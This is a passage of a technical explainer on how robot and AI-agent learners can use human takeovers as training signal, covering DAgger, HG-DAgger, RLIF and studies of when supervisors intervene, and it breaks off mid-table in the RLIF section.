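# What a human takeover signals about which part of an AI's behavior was wrong

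## Human takeovers as a source of training data

A person usually watches a robot while it is still learning a task. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car, or an operator stands beside a robot arm with a controller in hand. If the machine does something the person dislikes, the person takes control, fixes the problem and hands control back. The moment the person takes control is a takeover, which many papers call an intervention. The learner is the AI system in training, and the supervisor is the person (or, in simulations, the program) watching it. The correction is whatever the supervisor does between taking control and handing it back.

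Collecting training data from takeovers takes little extra work, since somebody has to watch the machine anyway, but interpreting the data is harder. A takeover shows that something displeased the supervisor, but not which action was at fault. A car about to leave the road may have made its bad turn three seconds earlier, while the log records only the moment the supervisor took the wheel. Any method that trains on takeovers has to assign blame among the learner's earlier actions, whether by design or by default. Researchers came to this problem through an older one about robots that copy people.

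### Copying an expert, and why small errors grow

Imitation learning trains a system on examples of an expert's behavior. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, an expert performs the task while a recorder stores each state (such as a camera image and the robot's joint angles) with the action the expert chose. Supervised learning then uses these pairs to fit a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Nobody has to write down a numerical reward for doing the task well, which is much of the appeal in robotics, as Luo, Dong and colleagues note in *RLIF* (2023).

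The weak point is that a policy's actions determine which states it meets next. A car that steers badly has to make its next decision from a different position on the road, while a spam filter that misjudges one message still receives the same next message.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the number of errors a cloned policy makes. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, one would hope for about Tε errors over T steps, but the number can grow as large as T²ε. At each step there is a chance ε of a first error, which can carry the learner into states that no demonstration covers, where it may keep erring for up to T steps. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the hoped-for number is 0.5 errors and the bound is 25. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so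 a better proof would not eliminate the problem.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, trained a small quadrotor to dodge trees in a forest by copying a human pilot. Good pilots steer around trees early, so most of the recorded examples show straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller is a little worse than the pilot and eventually ends up heading straight for a trunk, closer than the pilot ever came. It then needs to turn hard, but the data contain no hard turns, and more demonstrations of the same kind do not help.

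### DAgger: a label for every state the learner visits

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert demonstrates the task, and behavioral cloning produces a first policy. That policy then acts, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have chosen. The new state-action pairs join the earlier ones, a new policy trains on all of them, and the cycle repeats. While the policy acts, DAgger can also execute the expert's action instead of the policy's at each step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round.

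Because the labels now cover the states the learner itself reaches, the extra cost grows only in proportion to uTε. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from the next step on. If the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, u is a small constant. If a mistake cannot be corrected, u can grow with T, and the guarantee is then no better than behavioral cloning's.

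In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that a cloned driver did not improve with more laps of human data, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so it never showed how to get free. The player trained with DAgger also got stuck, but the expert labeled those positions, and the player learned to get out.

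DAgger can outperform behavioral cloning even with fewer labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares the two on a robot that pulls objects out of clutter. With 26,373 labels in each case, the success rate was 66.7% when all the labels came from states the teacher had reached and 87.8% when DAgger included states the learner had visited. Behavioral cloning reached only 78.8% with more than four times as many labels.

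### People label badly when they are not in control

In DAgger, a human expert has to indicate what they would do while the machine does something else. In the drone project, the pilot moved a joystick whose commands the computer recorded but did not execute. Ross and colleagues saw bad labels from pilots who turned too hard, because they got no feedback on how the drone would respond, or too late, because they had to react to the drone's moves instead of anticipating their own. The team added a line on the screen that showed where the current command would lead, and let pilots label a replay at a third of the real speed. Trained on labels collected with such aids, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 km of flight.

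*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot study of demonstration and labeling, in which ten students taught a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student trained it once with 60 demonstrations by game controller, and once with 20 demonstrations plus 40 runs of the robot's own policy. They labeled those runs with a mouse while watching half-speed video. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labeled runs about 40%. Five of the students then tried to use the labeling interface to reproduce controls they had applied by hand. The correlation between the original and reproduced controls was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation.

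Bad labels may not explain the whole gap. The robot's own runs led into awkward positions that require complicated recoveries, which are harder to learn even from good labels. Laskey and colleagues also found, in simulations supervised by a flawless program, that DAgger's advantage disappeared once the policy was flexible enough to represent the expert's behavior. The 2026 object-retrieval result, a gain of 21 points with the same number of labels, suggests that the advantage does not always disappear. The point about human labelers has held up better. *RoboCopilot* (2025) still cites the difficulty of labeling after the fact, especially in manipulation, as a reason to let people take control instead.

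The drone pilots could take control or force an emergency landing to prevent a crash. In that project, a takeover was a safety measure that cut data collection short.

### HG-DAgger: only the human's steps become data

In *HG-DAgger* (the "HG" stands for "human-gated"), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) collected training data when a human took over. They reasoned that people choose better actions when they have uninterrupted control. They objected to DAgger's labeling and also to its random switching of control between human and learner, because a driver whose commands take effect only some of the time feels something like steering lag and tends to overcorrect.

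The method runs as follows:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and behavioral cloning produces a first policy.
2. The learner drives while the expert watches. When the expert judges that the learner has entered an unsafe region, the expert takes over.
3. The expert steers back to a safe and stable situation. The system stores every step under the expert's control as a training pair, and none of the learner's own steps.
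4. The expert hands control back, and the learner carries on.
5. At the end of the round the new pairs join the old ones, a new policy trains on all of them, and the next round begins.

The expert has in mind a permitted set P of safe states. A function g(x) equals 1 when the state x is outside P and 0 when it is inside. The machine executes the human's action when g is 1 and the learner's when g is 0, and only the steps with g = 1 enter the training set. Papers call g a gating function. It is a takeover rule, a model of when a supervisor takes over. This rule makes the strong assumption that the human reacts to the present state and does so the moment it leaves P. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

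The timing of takeovers also helps estimate which states are safe for the learner. The learner consists of several neural networks, whose outputs should be similar where training data are plentiful and vary more where data are thin. The system measures this variation as the learner's "doubt" (the norm of the vector of output variances) and logs it each time the expert takes over. After training, the system sets a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the log, because those takeovers happened under policies close to the final one. States with doubt below the threshold count as probably safe. The threshold is used to assess the finished policy, not to train it.

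#### The driving tests

Kelly and colleagues compared behavioral cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with parked cars about every 30 meters, each in a random lane. The learner had to weave between the cars without colliding or leaving the road. It received seven kinds of simple measurement, such as its speed, its heading and the distance to the nearest car ahead in each lane. All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert labels, and then went through five rounds of training with about 2,000 more labels in each.

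In simulation on eight fixed obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, as measured by both collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the expert's share of control fell. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels got worse as the driver felt more lag, though they did not test this separately.

The doubt threshold did well at separating safer starting states from more dangerous ones. The trained policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometer when it started from states below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures from states above it. Both groups came from the same range of positions, angles and speeds, so the threshold was detecting more than obviously hopeless starts. This is early evidence that the moments people choose for taking over carry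 information about which states are dangerous, though the result doesn't address which actions led to those states.

The real-world test used a full-size car with simulated obstacles. One human driver, who saw the obstacles on a display, controlled the car through a second steering wheel and set of pedals while a safety driver monitored it. On five obstacle layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and HG-DAgger had neither. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. The reported rates imply only about a kilometer of driving for each of the first two methods, so a difference of one collision means very little. Kelly and colleagues advise reading the car results as a sign that the method deserves further testing.

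*DeMaVLA* (2026), a robot model for handling cloth and other soft objects, uses a pipeline modeled on HG-DAgger. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for tabletop work, keeps only the human-controlled segments of successful episodes. When the Meituan team compared their model with a rival on folding garments, neither could do the task at all after training on successful demonstrations alone, and corrections substantially improved both. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) still use HG-DAgger as one of the baselines in *Q-OIL*, though they object that real corrections are often poor demonstrations.

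### Takeovers by the human and handovers at the robot's request

HG-DAgger needs someone to watch the robot all the time, so in practice each expert can supervise only one robot. A second family of methods lets the robot ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls these methods "robot-gated" and methods like HG-DAgger "human-gated".

ThriftyDAgger requests a handover when the state is unfamiliar or when the risk is high. It measures unfamiliarity much as HG-DAgger measures doubt. It calculates risk from the action value, written Q, which is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy afterwards, with distant rewards usually counting for less. ThriftyDAgger's reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so Q is a discounted chance of success, and the risk is 1 − Q. The supervisor chooses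 a target rate for requests, for instance 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets its thresholds to request help about that often.

On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded unaided in 73 of 100 trials, against 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behavioral cloning. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests for help were at least as informative as the moments a human chose. They may be right, but ThriftyDAgger also used about twice as many human actions per training episode as HG-DAgger (44 against 20), and more data would help any method. When a physical robot routed a cable, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar amounts of human action, and the gap shrank to 12 successes in 15 trials against 10. The advantage was clearest when ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. Participants averaged 5.1 successes per session when they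 had to watch all three robots, and 9.2 when the robots asked for help, even though they also played a memory game between requests.

Only a takeover that the human starts is evidence that the robot's behavior displeased someone. When the robot requests a handover, it is acting on its own estimate of novelty or risk, before any person has judged its behavior.

### One episode, step by step

An invented episode shows how much of the record HG-DAgger uses. A robot arm has to fit a peg into a hole, and the learner controls it from step 0. At step 30 the learner makes its real mistake by turning the wrist the wrong way, and the arm starts to drift away from the hole. The supervisor tolerates the drift until step 50, then takes over and corrects through step 58. The learner resumes at step 59, and the peg goes in at step 80.

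| Steps | Who acts | What happens | Does HG-DAgger train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | Learner | Sound approach | No |
| 30 | Learner | The real mistake | No |
| 31–49 | Learner | Drift away from the hole | No |
| 50–58 | Supervisor | Correction | Yes |
| 59–80 | Learner | Peg goes in at step 80 | No |

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions to blame or credit for a later event. Here the event is the takeover at step 50, and any of the learner's fifty earlier actions could have been the mistake. The obvious place to look is the pre-takeover segment, which is the learner's states and actions in the steps just before the takeover. How far back this segment reaches is a choice. A ten-step segment would miss the mistake here because this is a late takeover, one that comes well after the error that made it necessary.

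HG-DAgger does not perform credit assignment. It adds nine pairs to the training set, for steps 50 to 58, and drops the other 72 steps. The nine pairs demonstrate how to bring a badly placed peg back to the hole. None of them covers the state at step 30, so the retrained policy may well turn the wrist the wrong way again and then recover more neatly. Its behavior at step 30 could still change, because training a neural network on one state also shifts its output in similar states, but nothing directs that change toward the correct action. The doubt log does not help either, because it records the learner's doubt at step 50.

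In DAgger, an expert labels every state the learner visits, so the data would have included the correct turn of the wrist at step 30, where the learner got it wrong. Because each action has its own label, there is no need to divide blame among several actions. HG-DAgger gives up that coverage to get labels from a person who is actually in control, which is a good trade for many tasks, but its learner practices recovery more than avoidance. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy trained on that correction learns to slam on the brakes, when it would do much better to stay out of such situations. On some tasks, learning from corrections alone provably fails.

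Later methods make use of the discarded steps. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) lists several, including Sirius, which gives less weight to the learner's actions just before a takeover. In Rollback, the Meituan team's variant, an operator who sees a failure coming pauses the robot, picks an earlier moment in the recording, returns the robot to it and demonstrates a better continuation. In the invented episode, an operator who judged well would go back to step 30, and the learner's steps from 30 to 49 would become an example of what to avoid. *Meituan-Robotics-0* reports that a policy trained on both the learner's steps and the operator's corrections plugged in an Ethernet cable in 70% of 30 trials, and that HG-DAgger had a lower success rate with data from the same episodes. Rollback requires the operator to pick the right moment and someone to restore the scene. When the scene can't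 be restored, the Meituan team uses ordinary takeovers and keeps only the correction.

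## When people take over, and whether that points to an error

In the peg episode, the supervisor took over at step 50, twenty steps after the real mistake. A method that attributes the mistake to the learner's last action, at step 49, relies on five assumptions about the supervisor. Any of them can be false without the log showing it.

| Premise | How it could fail in the peg episode |
|---|---|
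| The supervisor was watching. | The supervisor looked away at step 25 and looked back just before step 50. |
| The supervisor judged the current action, not the situation or the recent trend. | The action at step 49 was harmless, but the arm had been drifting since step 31. |
| The supervisor acted at once. | The supervisor saw the wrong turn at step 30 and waited to see if the learner would recover. |
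| The supervisor judged correctly. | The learner was on an odd path that would have worked. |
| The supervisor kept the same standard throughout. | An hour earlier, the supervisor let a similar drift go on for twice as long. |

The premise about judging the current action matters most when choosing a method. In HG-DAgger's gating function, people react to the present state, and *RLIF* simulates a supervisor who reacts to the present action when a better one was available. Researchers develop many of these methods with simulated supervisors because human ones are slow and expensive. If the simulation gets the timing of takeovers wrong, they may pick a method that works only with simulated people.

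### Poor actions or falling progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the premise in a pilot study. Eight people with experience teleoperating robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks from Robomimic, a standard set of manipulation tasks. The arm was learning by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. The supervisors watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the gripper in three dimensions. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 episodes and 200,000 transitions (records of single steps).

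The team trained a strong reference policy for each task to score the arm's behavior independently of the participants. The state value V is the expected discounted reward from a state if the reference policy acts from there. Only success earns a reward, so V is lower the more steps the task still needs. The action value Q is the expected discounted reward if the arm takes a given action in a state and the reference policy acts from the next step on.

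The ratio of the Q of the learner's action to the Q of the reference policy's choice in the same state was nearly identical at takeovers and at other times. If people were reacting to poor actions, it should have been lower at takeovers. But progress, measured as the change in V over the last few steps, was lower before takeovers than at other times, for every participant and on every task. Plots of single episodes show people stepping in after V has leveled off or dropped.

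The team turned this finding into a takeover rule. If V(t) is the value of the state at step t, the probability of a takeover at that step is

α if V(t) − V(t − k) < δ, and β otherwise.

Here k is the length of the window, δ is the threshold, and α and β come from the rates at which people took over. The team tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted human takeovers, 9 steps and −0.158. Because this threshold is negative, V has to fall, not just level off as the paper's description of stalling progress suggests. Suppose V falls from 0.60 to 0.44. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, the arm has gone from about 51 steps from success to about 81. Losing that much progress in nine steps looks more like dropping the object than hesitating.

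A drop that sharp could also mean that the supervisor saw one bad action, such as opening the gripper too early, and needed a few steps to react. By the time of the takeover, V would already have fallen and the learner's current action would look ordinary, which matches the data. In that case the supervisor is objecting to one earlier action, whereas a supervisor who judges the trend is objecting to the whole stretch. Teegavarapu and colleagues favor the trend, but their analysis doesn't rule out the slow reaction. It would help to know whether V usually falls in a single step or gradually before a takeover.

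The choice of measure may also have favored progress. Q is calculated as if the expert takes control from the next step on, so it should be much lower only for actions that are hard to undo. A run of slightly poor actions, each easy to reverse, would hardly show in Q at any one step but would show clearly in V over nine steps. Still, simulated supervisors like the one in *RLIF* rely on the same kind of comparison, so the result counts against them whatever the reason for it.

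### How well falling progress predicts a takeover

Teegavarapu and colleagues also checked how well their rule predicts takeovers in held-out data. They compared it with a rule that predicts a takeover when the learner's action is poor, and with random guesses at the rate people took over. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted. The precision of random guessing equals the takeover rate, so people must have taken over in about 84 of every 1,000 states. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that figure.

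| Rule | Precision | Recall | Alarms per 1,000 states | Takeovers caught, out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |
| Poor action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but about five out of six of its alarms are false, which means people let most setbacks pass. Some of the false alarms may be near misses, since an alarm a few steps before the real takeover counts as false.

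For assigning blame, recall matters more than precision, because the learner observes the takeover and has to infer whether progress had fallen beforehand. Progress had fallen before 61% of takeovers, compared with 29% of all states. The poor-action rule raised an alarm at 45% of takeovers and in 33% of all states. A takeover is therefore moderate evidence of a recent setback but only weak evidence that the current action was poor.

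Takeovers are hard to predict outside robotics too. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people shared web tasks with an AI agent that clicks and types in a browser. They trained language models to predict the steps at which a person would intervene. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.30 for takeovers (F1 combines precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect score). The progress rule's figures work out to an F1 of 0.27, but the comparison is rough because takeovers were rarer in the robot data. In the web data, a model that never predicts a takeover is right at 85% of steps.

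A more serious weakness of the robot study than its size is that its finding, that people respond to progress, may partly reflect the participants' instructions. They intervened when they judged that the arm was failing or making insufficient progress. If they had been told to do so, people told to stop unsafe movements instead might well have responded to single actions. The paper also describes both the data used to choose k and δ and the data used to test the rule as held-out, so the test may not have been fully independent.

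Teegavarapu and colleagues found further support by comparing how learning algorithms rank under real and simulated supervisors. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and the team ranked the algorithms by final success rate. The team then repeated this with three simulated supervisors that differed only in when they took over. The supervisor that followed the progress rule reproduced the human ranking exactly. The one that reacted to poor actions instead favored HG-DAgger, and the one that took over at random favored a reinforcement learning method that learned little with real people.

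A perfect match in the order of six algorithms would happen by chance 1 time in 720, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But two of the six are versions of the team's own method, Q-OIL, and two others barely learned anything in the time allowed, so their order could easily change. The result is a good reason to use the progress rule in simulations, but it is weaker evidence about why any particular person took over.

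### Parents who run out of patience

Teegavarapu and colleagues compare their finding with research on parents who take over from struggling children. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) model a parent who doesn't know how skilled the child is and learns by watching the child try a task repeatedly. The parent starts with an estimate p of the chance that an attempt will succeed, and lowers it after every failure. Waiting for another attempt carries a penalty c, for the time or frustration involved. The parent values the child's own success at S and finishing the task for the child at R, which is lower because the child learns less.

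The parent compares the value of taking over now with the expected value of waiting. Waiting costs c and brings S with probability p. Otherwise the parent faces the same choice again with a lower estimate. Since p can only fall while the child keeps failing, the comparison reduces to a threshold. The parent takes over once

p < c / (S − R).

Suppose a parent starts with an estimate of 10%, held as firmly as if the child had already succeeded once in ten tries. After n more failures, the estimate is 1/(10 + n). With S = 1, R = 0 and c = 0.05, the parent takes over after the eleventh failure. The eleventh attempt may have been no worse than the first, so it would be a mistake to blame that attempt in particular. If the parent is in a hurry and c doubles to 0.10, the parent takes over after the first failure, although the child has done nothing differently.

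Shachnai and colleagues tested the model on 60 parents and their four- and five-year-old children. The children had to put on hockey gear, which involved 11 subtasks, and the researchers recorded which ones the parents did for them. Parents took over more on subtasks that had taken other children longer, and more when they rated their own child as less capable. They took over less if they had read a note saying that getting dressed builds skills such as problem-solving. Subtask difficulty clearly affected how much parents took over when they thought their child unskilled, but had no detectable effect when they thought their child highly skilled. The full model reproduced these patterns, but versions that left out either skill beliefs or subtask difficulty did not.

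This is good evidence that the same struggle can lead one person to take over and another to wait. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the analysis covered which subtasks parents completed, not when they stepped in. The step-by-step loss of confidence, the part most relevant to robots, remains an assumption. Parents also rated their child's skill after the dressing session, so taking over may have lowered the ratings, and a low opinion of the child's skill may have led parents to take over. Someone supervising a warehouse robot may also care much less than a parent about letting the learner succeed alone.

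### When people grab a robot arm

The largest of these robot studies, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), used data from 120 people who each watched a physical robot arm place colored shapes into matching holes 64 times in about an hour. Participants could grab the arm and guide it at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following planned motions, some of which led to the wrong hole or missed the holes. The data cover 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections, counting only the first correction in each trial.

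Only 6.5% of corrections began before the arm had completed 70% of its path. Starting late in the motion doesn't mean they came long after an error, because all the holes are on the same board and an arm heading for the wrong one may look fine until the last stretch.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would correct each motion, using seven features of the motion. Then they removed one feature at a time and retrained. They did this separately for corrections that began within the first 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the path.

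| Feature | What it measures | Effect of removing it on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | How much the latest step lengthened the total path to the goal | Worse at 80%, 90% and 100% |
| Direction toward the goal | Whether the arm was moving straight at the goal | Worse at 80% and 90% |
| Match with a natural motion | Whether the arm was moving as a smooth controller would | Worse at 80% |
| Steadiness | Whether the arm kept its direction from one step to the next | Worse at 100% |
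| Distance to the goal | How far the arm was from the correct hole | Better at 70%, 80% and 90% |

The other two features were the arm's distance from the smooth controller's path and the arm's legibility, meaning how early an observer can tell where it is going. Removing these two made little difference, and removing any single feature didn't make the model much worse. The full model also beat one that used efficiency alone, which is how many earlier studies represent people's decisions to step in.

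Removing distance to the goal improved the predictions. This appears to conflict with the view that people respond to progress, since the researchers included that feature as their measure of task progress. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to the distance itself than to cues such as direction and efficiency, which reduces the conflict. Progress in the Q-OIL study is a change in value, and the closest counterpart here is the rate at which distance shrinks. That rate depends on direction, and removing direction did hurt the predictions. Distance alone may have been a misleading cue, because the arm approaches the board in both good and bad trials.

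The robots in the two studies also failed in different ways. The simulated arm was still learning and could get stuck or lose progress, which shows up as a falling V. The physical arm moved smoothly through its plan, and when it failed, it had usually aimed for the wrong place. People may well watch for different signs in each robot, so a single takeover rule may not fit all robots.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion and not only on the current state. Other evidence supports that view, but their comparison of two models does not test it, because both models could use the whole sequence of steps and differed only in the number of features. A fair test would include a model that is given one step at a time.

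#### Timing as a clue to the person's goal

The study also uses the timing of a correction to estimate which target the person wants, a separate question from what to blame. Suppose the arm is carrying a red square toward the green hole and someone grabs the arm. If the green hole were the right target, the person would have little reason to step in then, so the timing alone counts against green. The researchers calculated how likely a correction at that moment would be for each possible target, then combined this with an estimate based on where the person gripped the arm and which way they first pushed.

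For corrections that began within the first 90% of the motion, combining timing with the arm's position located the goal better than either clue did alone. At the start of a correction, the person has hardly moved the arm, so its position still fits several targets and timing can help to choose between them. By the end of the correction, timing added nothing, because people usually let go of the arm right next to the correct hole.

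When the researchers included the corrections made latest in the motion, adding timing made the early estimate worse than using position alone. Someone who grabs the arm in the last tenth of its path is usually already close to the goal. The weighting may also have contributed, since the researchers gave timing a weight of 0.8 after tuning on corrections from the first 80% of the motion. Timing therefore helped only with earlier corrections, and most corrections in the dataset came late.

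### Takeovers with no error behind them

A person can also take over for reasons unrelated to the quality of the learner's behavior. Guo and colleagues found three kinds of reason in the post-task notes and open-ended answers from their web study. People corrected mistakes, or rescued an agent that kept repeating a useless action. They stepped in over preferences they had never stated, such as a brand of toothpaste, and some noticed these preferences only when the agent chose differently. And they took control in advance, to handle a tricky menu or prevent a mistake they could not undo. When a preference was unstated, the agent's action was reasonable given what it knew, and the instruction was at fault. A person who takes control in advance does so before the bad action has happened.

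Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much larger group, the users of its programming agent Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. But 7% came from people who already had enough help to continue alone, 7% from people who wanted to do the next step themselves, and 5% from people who had changed their requirements. At least 19% of the interruptions therefore point to no error by the agent.

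These figures need some care because Claude itself sorted the interruptions into categories, and the listed reasons cover only 68% of the sample. Interruptions also differ from takeovers, since the user may just type a new instruction. Even so, a method that penalizes every interruption would punish the agent for finishing its useful work early. Robot operators have fewer reasons to step in than programmers do, so the share of takeovers not caused by an error is probably lower in a robot laboratory, though none of these studies measured it.

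In some systems, people decide whether to take over based on a prediction of what the AI will do. The system in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) shows the supervisor the learner's predicted path over the next several steps. A supervisor who takes over is objecting to that path, and the learner's earlier actions may all have been fine.

### Attention and reaction time

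A takeover shows that the supervisor was paying attention at that moment, but not how long they had been. If someone glances up from a phone and finds the robot arm off course, the time of the takeover depends mostly on when they looked up, and the error could have happened at any point while they were looking away. The robot studies all gave participants a single machine to watch and a clear job to do, so the participants were probably at their most attentive.

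Even attentive supervisors hesitate. While collecting driving data in simulation, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw delays they had not asked for. Sometimes the human expert failed to react in time, and sometimes the expert saw a mistake developing and may have waited for the car to recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Under the paper's takeover rule, the supervisor steps in when errors over a recent window add up to more than a set tolerance, which accounts for small errors that matter only in combination.

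### Mistaken takeovers and shifting standards

The physical-arm project also measured how often people step in when they should not. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 participants. Half supervised a robot whose plan would succeed in 75% of trials, and the other half supervised one whose plan would succeed in 25%. Every motion was planned in advance, so the researchers knew what would have happened without a correction.

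| | Good robot (75% success) | Poor robot (25% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

People were stricter with the good robot, though the researchers had expected them to trust it and leave it alone. When its motion was direct or easy to read, people also stepped in sooner, with about 14% to 16% of the path left, compared with 4% to 5% for the poor robot. The researchers suggest that a capable robot raises expectations, so people react to any sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

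The timing result is somewhat less reliable than the error rates in the table. The timing analysis treats each person's many corrections as independent, which exaggerates the statistical certainty, while the error-rate analysis uses one figure per participant. The error rates vary a lot between people, especially the rate of unnecessary corrections to the good robot.

This pattern could be a problem when a learner improves during training. If supervisors become stricter as it gets better, they may take over late in training because of a flaw they ignored in the first hour. In a method that pools all takeovers, the same behavior would then count as acceptable early in training and unacceptable later. However, no participant in the study saw a robot improve, so applying a difference between two groups of people to one person over time is a guess. Participants did miss more necessary corrections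 in the first half of the session than in the second, so people's standards or skills do change within an hour.

Zhu and colleagues assume the reverse. In their experiments, the supervisor's tolerance rises as the learner improves, on the reasoning that a person who trusts the machine lets small errors go. The evidence from the physical arm suggests that people supervise better robots more strictly, at least on short, simple tasks when they are standing beside the machine. On long drives with few incidents, boredom could easily make supervisors more tolerant, as Zhu and colleagues assume.

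Experience with a system also changes people's behavior. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Many experienced users had stopped approving each action in advance and instead let the agent run, stepping in when something needed attention. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they had become harder to please, because they interrupted to raise objections that a new user would have raised by refusing permission.

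Standards also differ between people. Guo and colleagues sorted their 20 web users into four groups by how often and how late they stepped in, how much they then did themselves, and whether they gave control back. One group almost never intervened. A second intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task without the agent. A third took over often and traded control back and forth. The fourth made short, early corrections and reliably returned control. Twenty people is a small sample for four groups, and the researchers chose the number of groups themselves. But if people differ by anything like this much, a takeover by someone who rarely steps in is stronger evidence of trouble than one by someone who often does. A learner that pools their data without recording who took over can't distinguish the two kinds of takeover.

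## Blaming the last action before the takeover

The simplest way to learn from the timing of a takeover is to mark the learner's last action before it as bad. Luo and colleagues do this in RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), where the reward comes entirely from the timing of takeovers. They argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, so the moment a supervisor steps in may be more useful than the correction.

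### How RLIF turns takeovers into rewards

1. The learner acts while the supervisor watches. The supervisor can take over at any step and keep control for a few steps.
2. The system gives a reward of −1 to the transition just before the takeover and 0 to every other transition, including those under the supervisor's control.
3. All the transitions join the training data, which can also include a few earlier demonstrations with a reward of 0.
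4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on everything collected so far, and the next round begins.

Since much of the data comes from the supervisor or from older versions of the policy, the algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not choose. Luo and colleagues use an existing off-policy algorithm, RLPD, unchanged. The learner never gets a reward for finishing the task, so it learns the task only to the extent that doing it well keeps the supervisor from stepping in.

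In the peg episode, the action at step 49 gets a reward of −1. The wrong turn of the wrist at step 30 gets 0, the same as the good approach before it. These rewards are only the starting point for the learner's estimates, although they appear to penalize the wrong action.

### How the penalty reaches the real mistake

The learner chooses actions by their value Q, which includes future rewards. Value learning repeatedly adjusts each estimate toward

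Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor. The action at step 49 gets a value of −1. The action at step 48 has no penalty of its own but leads to step 49, so its value becomes γ × (−1). Each further step back multiplies the penalty by γ again.

Suppose the wrong turn always leads to a takeover at step 50, with no second takeover afterwards. The values are then:

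| Step | Distance from the penalized step | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 40 | 9 | −0.91 | −0.39 |
| 30 (the real mistake) | 19 | −0.83 | −0.14 |

If a takeover follows the wrong turn only half the time, the values at step 30 shrink to −0.41 and −0.07. RLIF uses a discount factor of 0.99, so most of the penalty remains after a delay of this length.

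The last action still has the worst value, but the learner's behavior depends on how an action compares with the alternatives in the same state. By step 49, the arm is so far off course that a takeover is coming whatever it does, so every available action is worth about −1 and switching gains almost nothing. At step 30, the correct turn would avoid the takeover, so it is worth about 0, compared with −0.83 for the wrong turn. The learner therefore has the most to gain by changing the action that led to the takeover. With γ = 0.9, the gain is only 0.14, which errors in the estimates could easily hide.

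The estimated values of the steps before the mistake also fall while the learner keeps making the wrong turn, and they recover once it stops.

#### Separating harmful actions from harmless ones

This comparison needs episodes in which the learner did something else. If it turns the wrong way every time, nothing in the data shows that the other turn is better, although random exploration or a demonstration may supply an example. Suppose the learner has tried both turns at step 30, and has also tried two harmless movements at step 49 with the arm already off course:

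| Situation | Action | Takeovers at step 50, per 100 episodes | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30 | Wrong turn | 80 | −0.66 |
| Step 30 | Correct turn | 10 | −0.08 |
| Step 49, off course | Nudge the arm upward | 90 | −0.90 |
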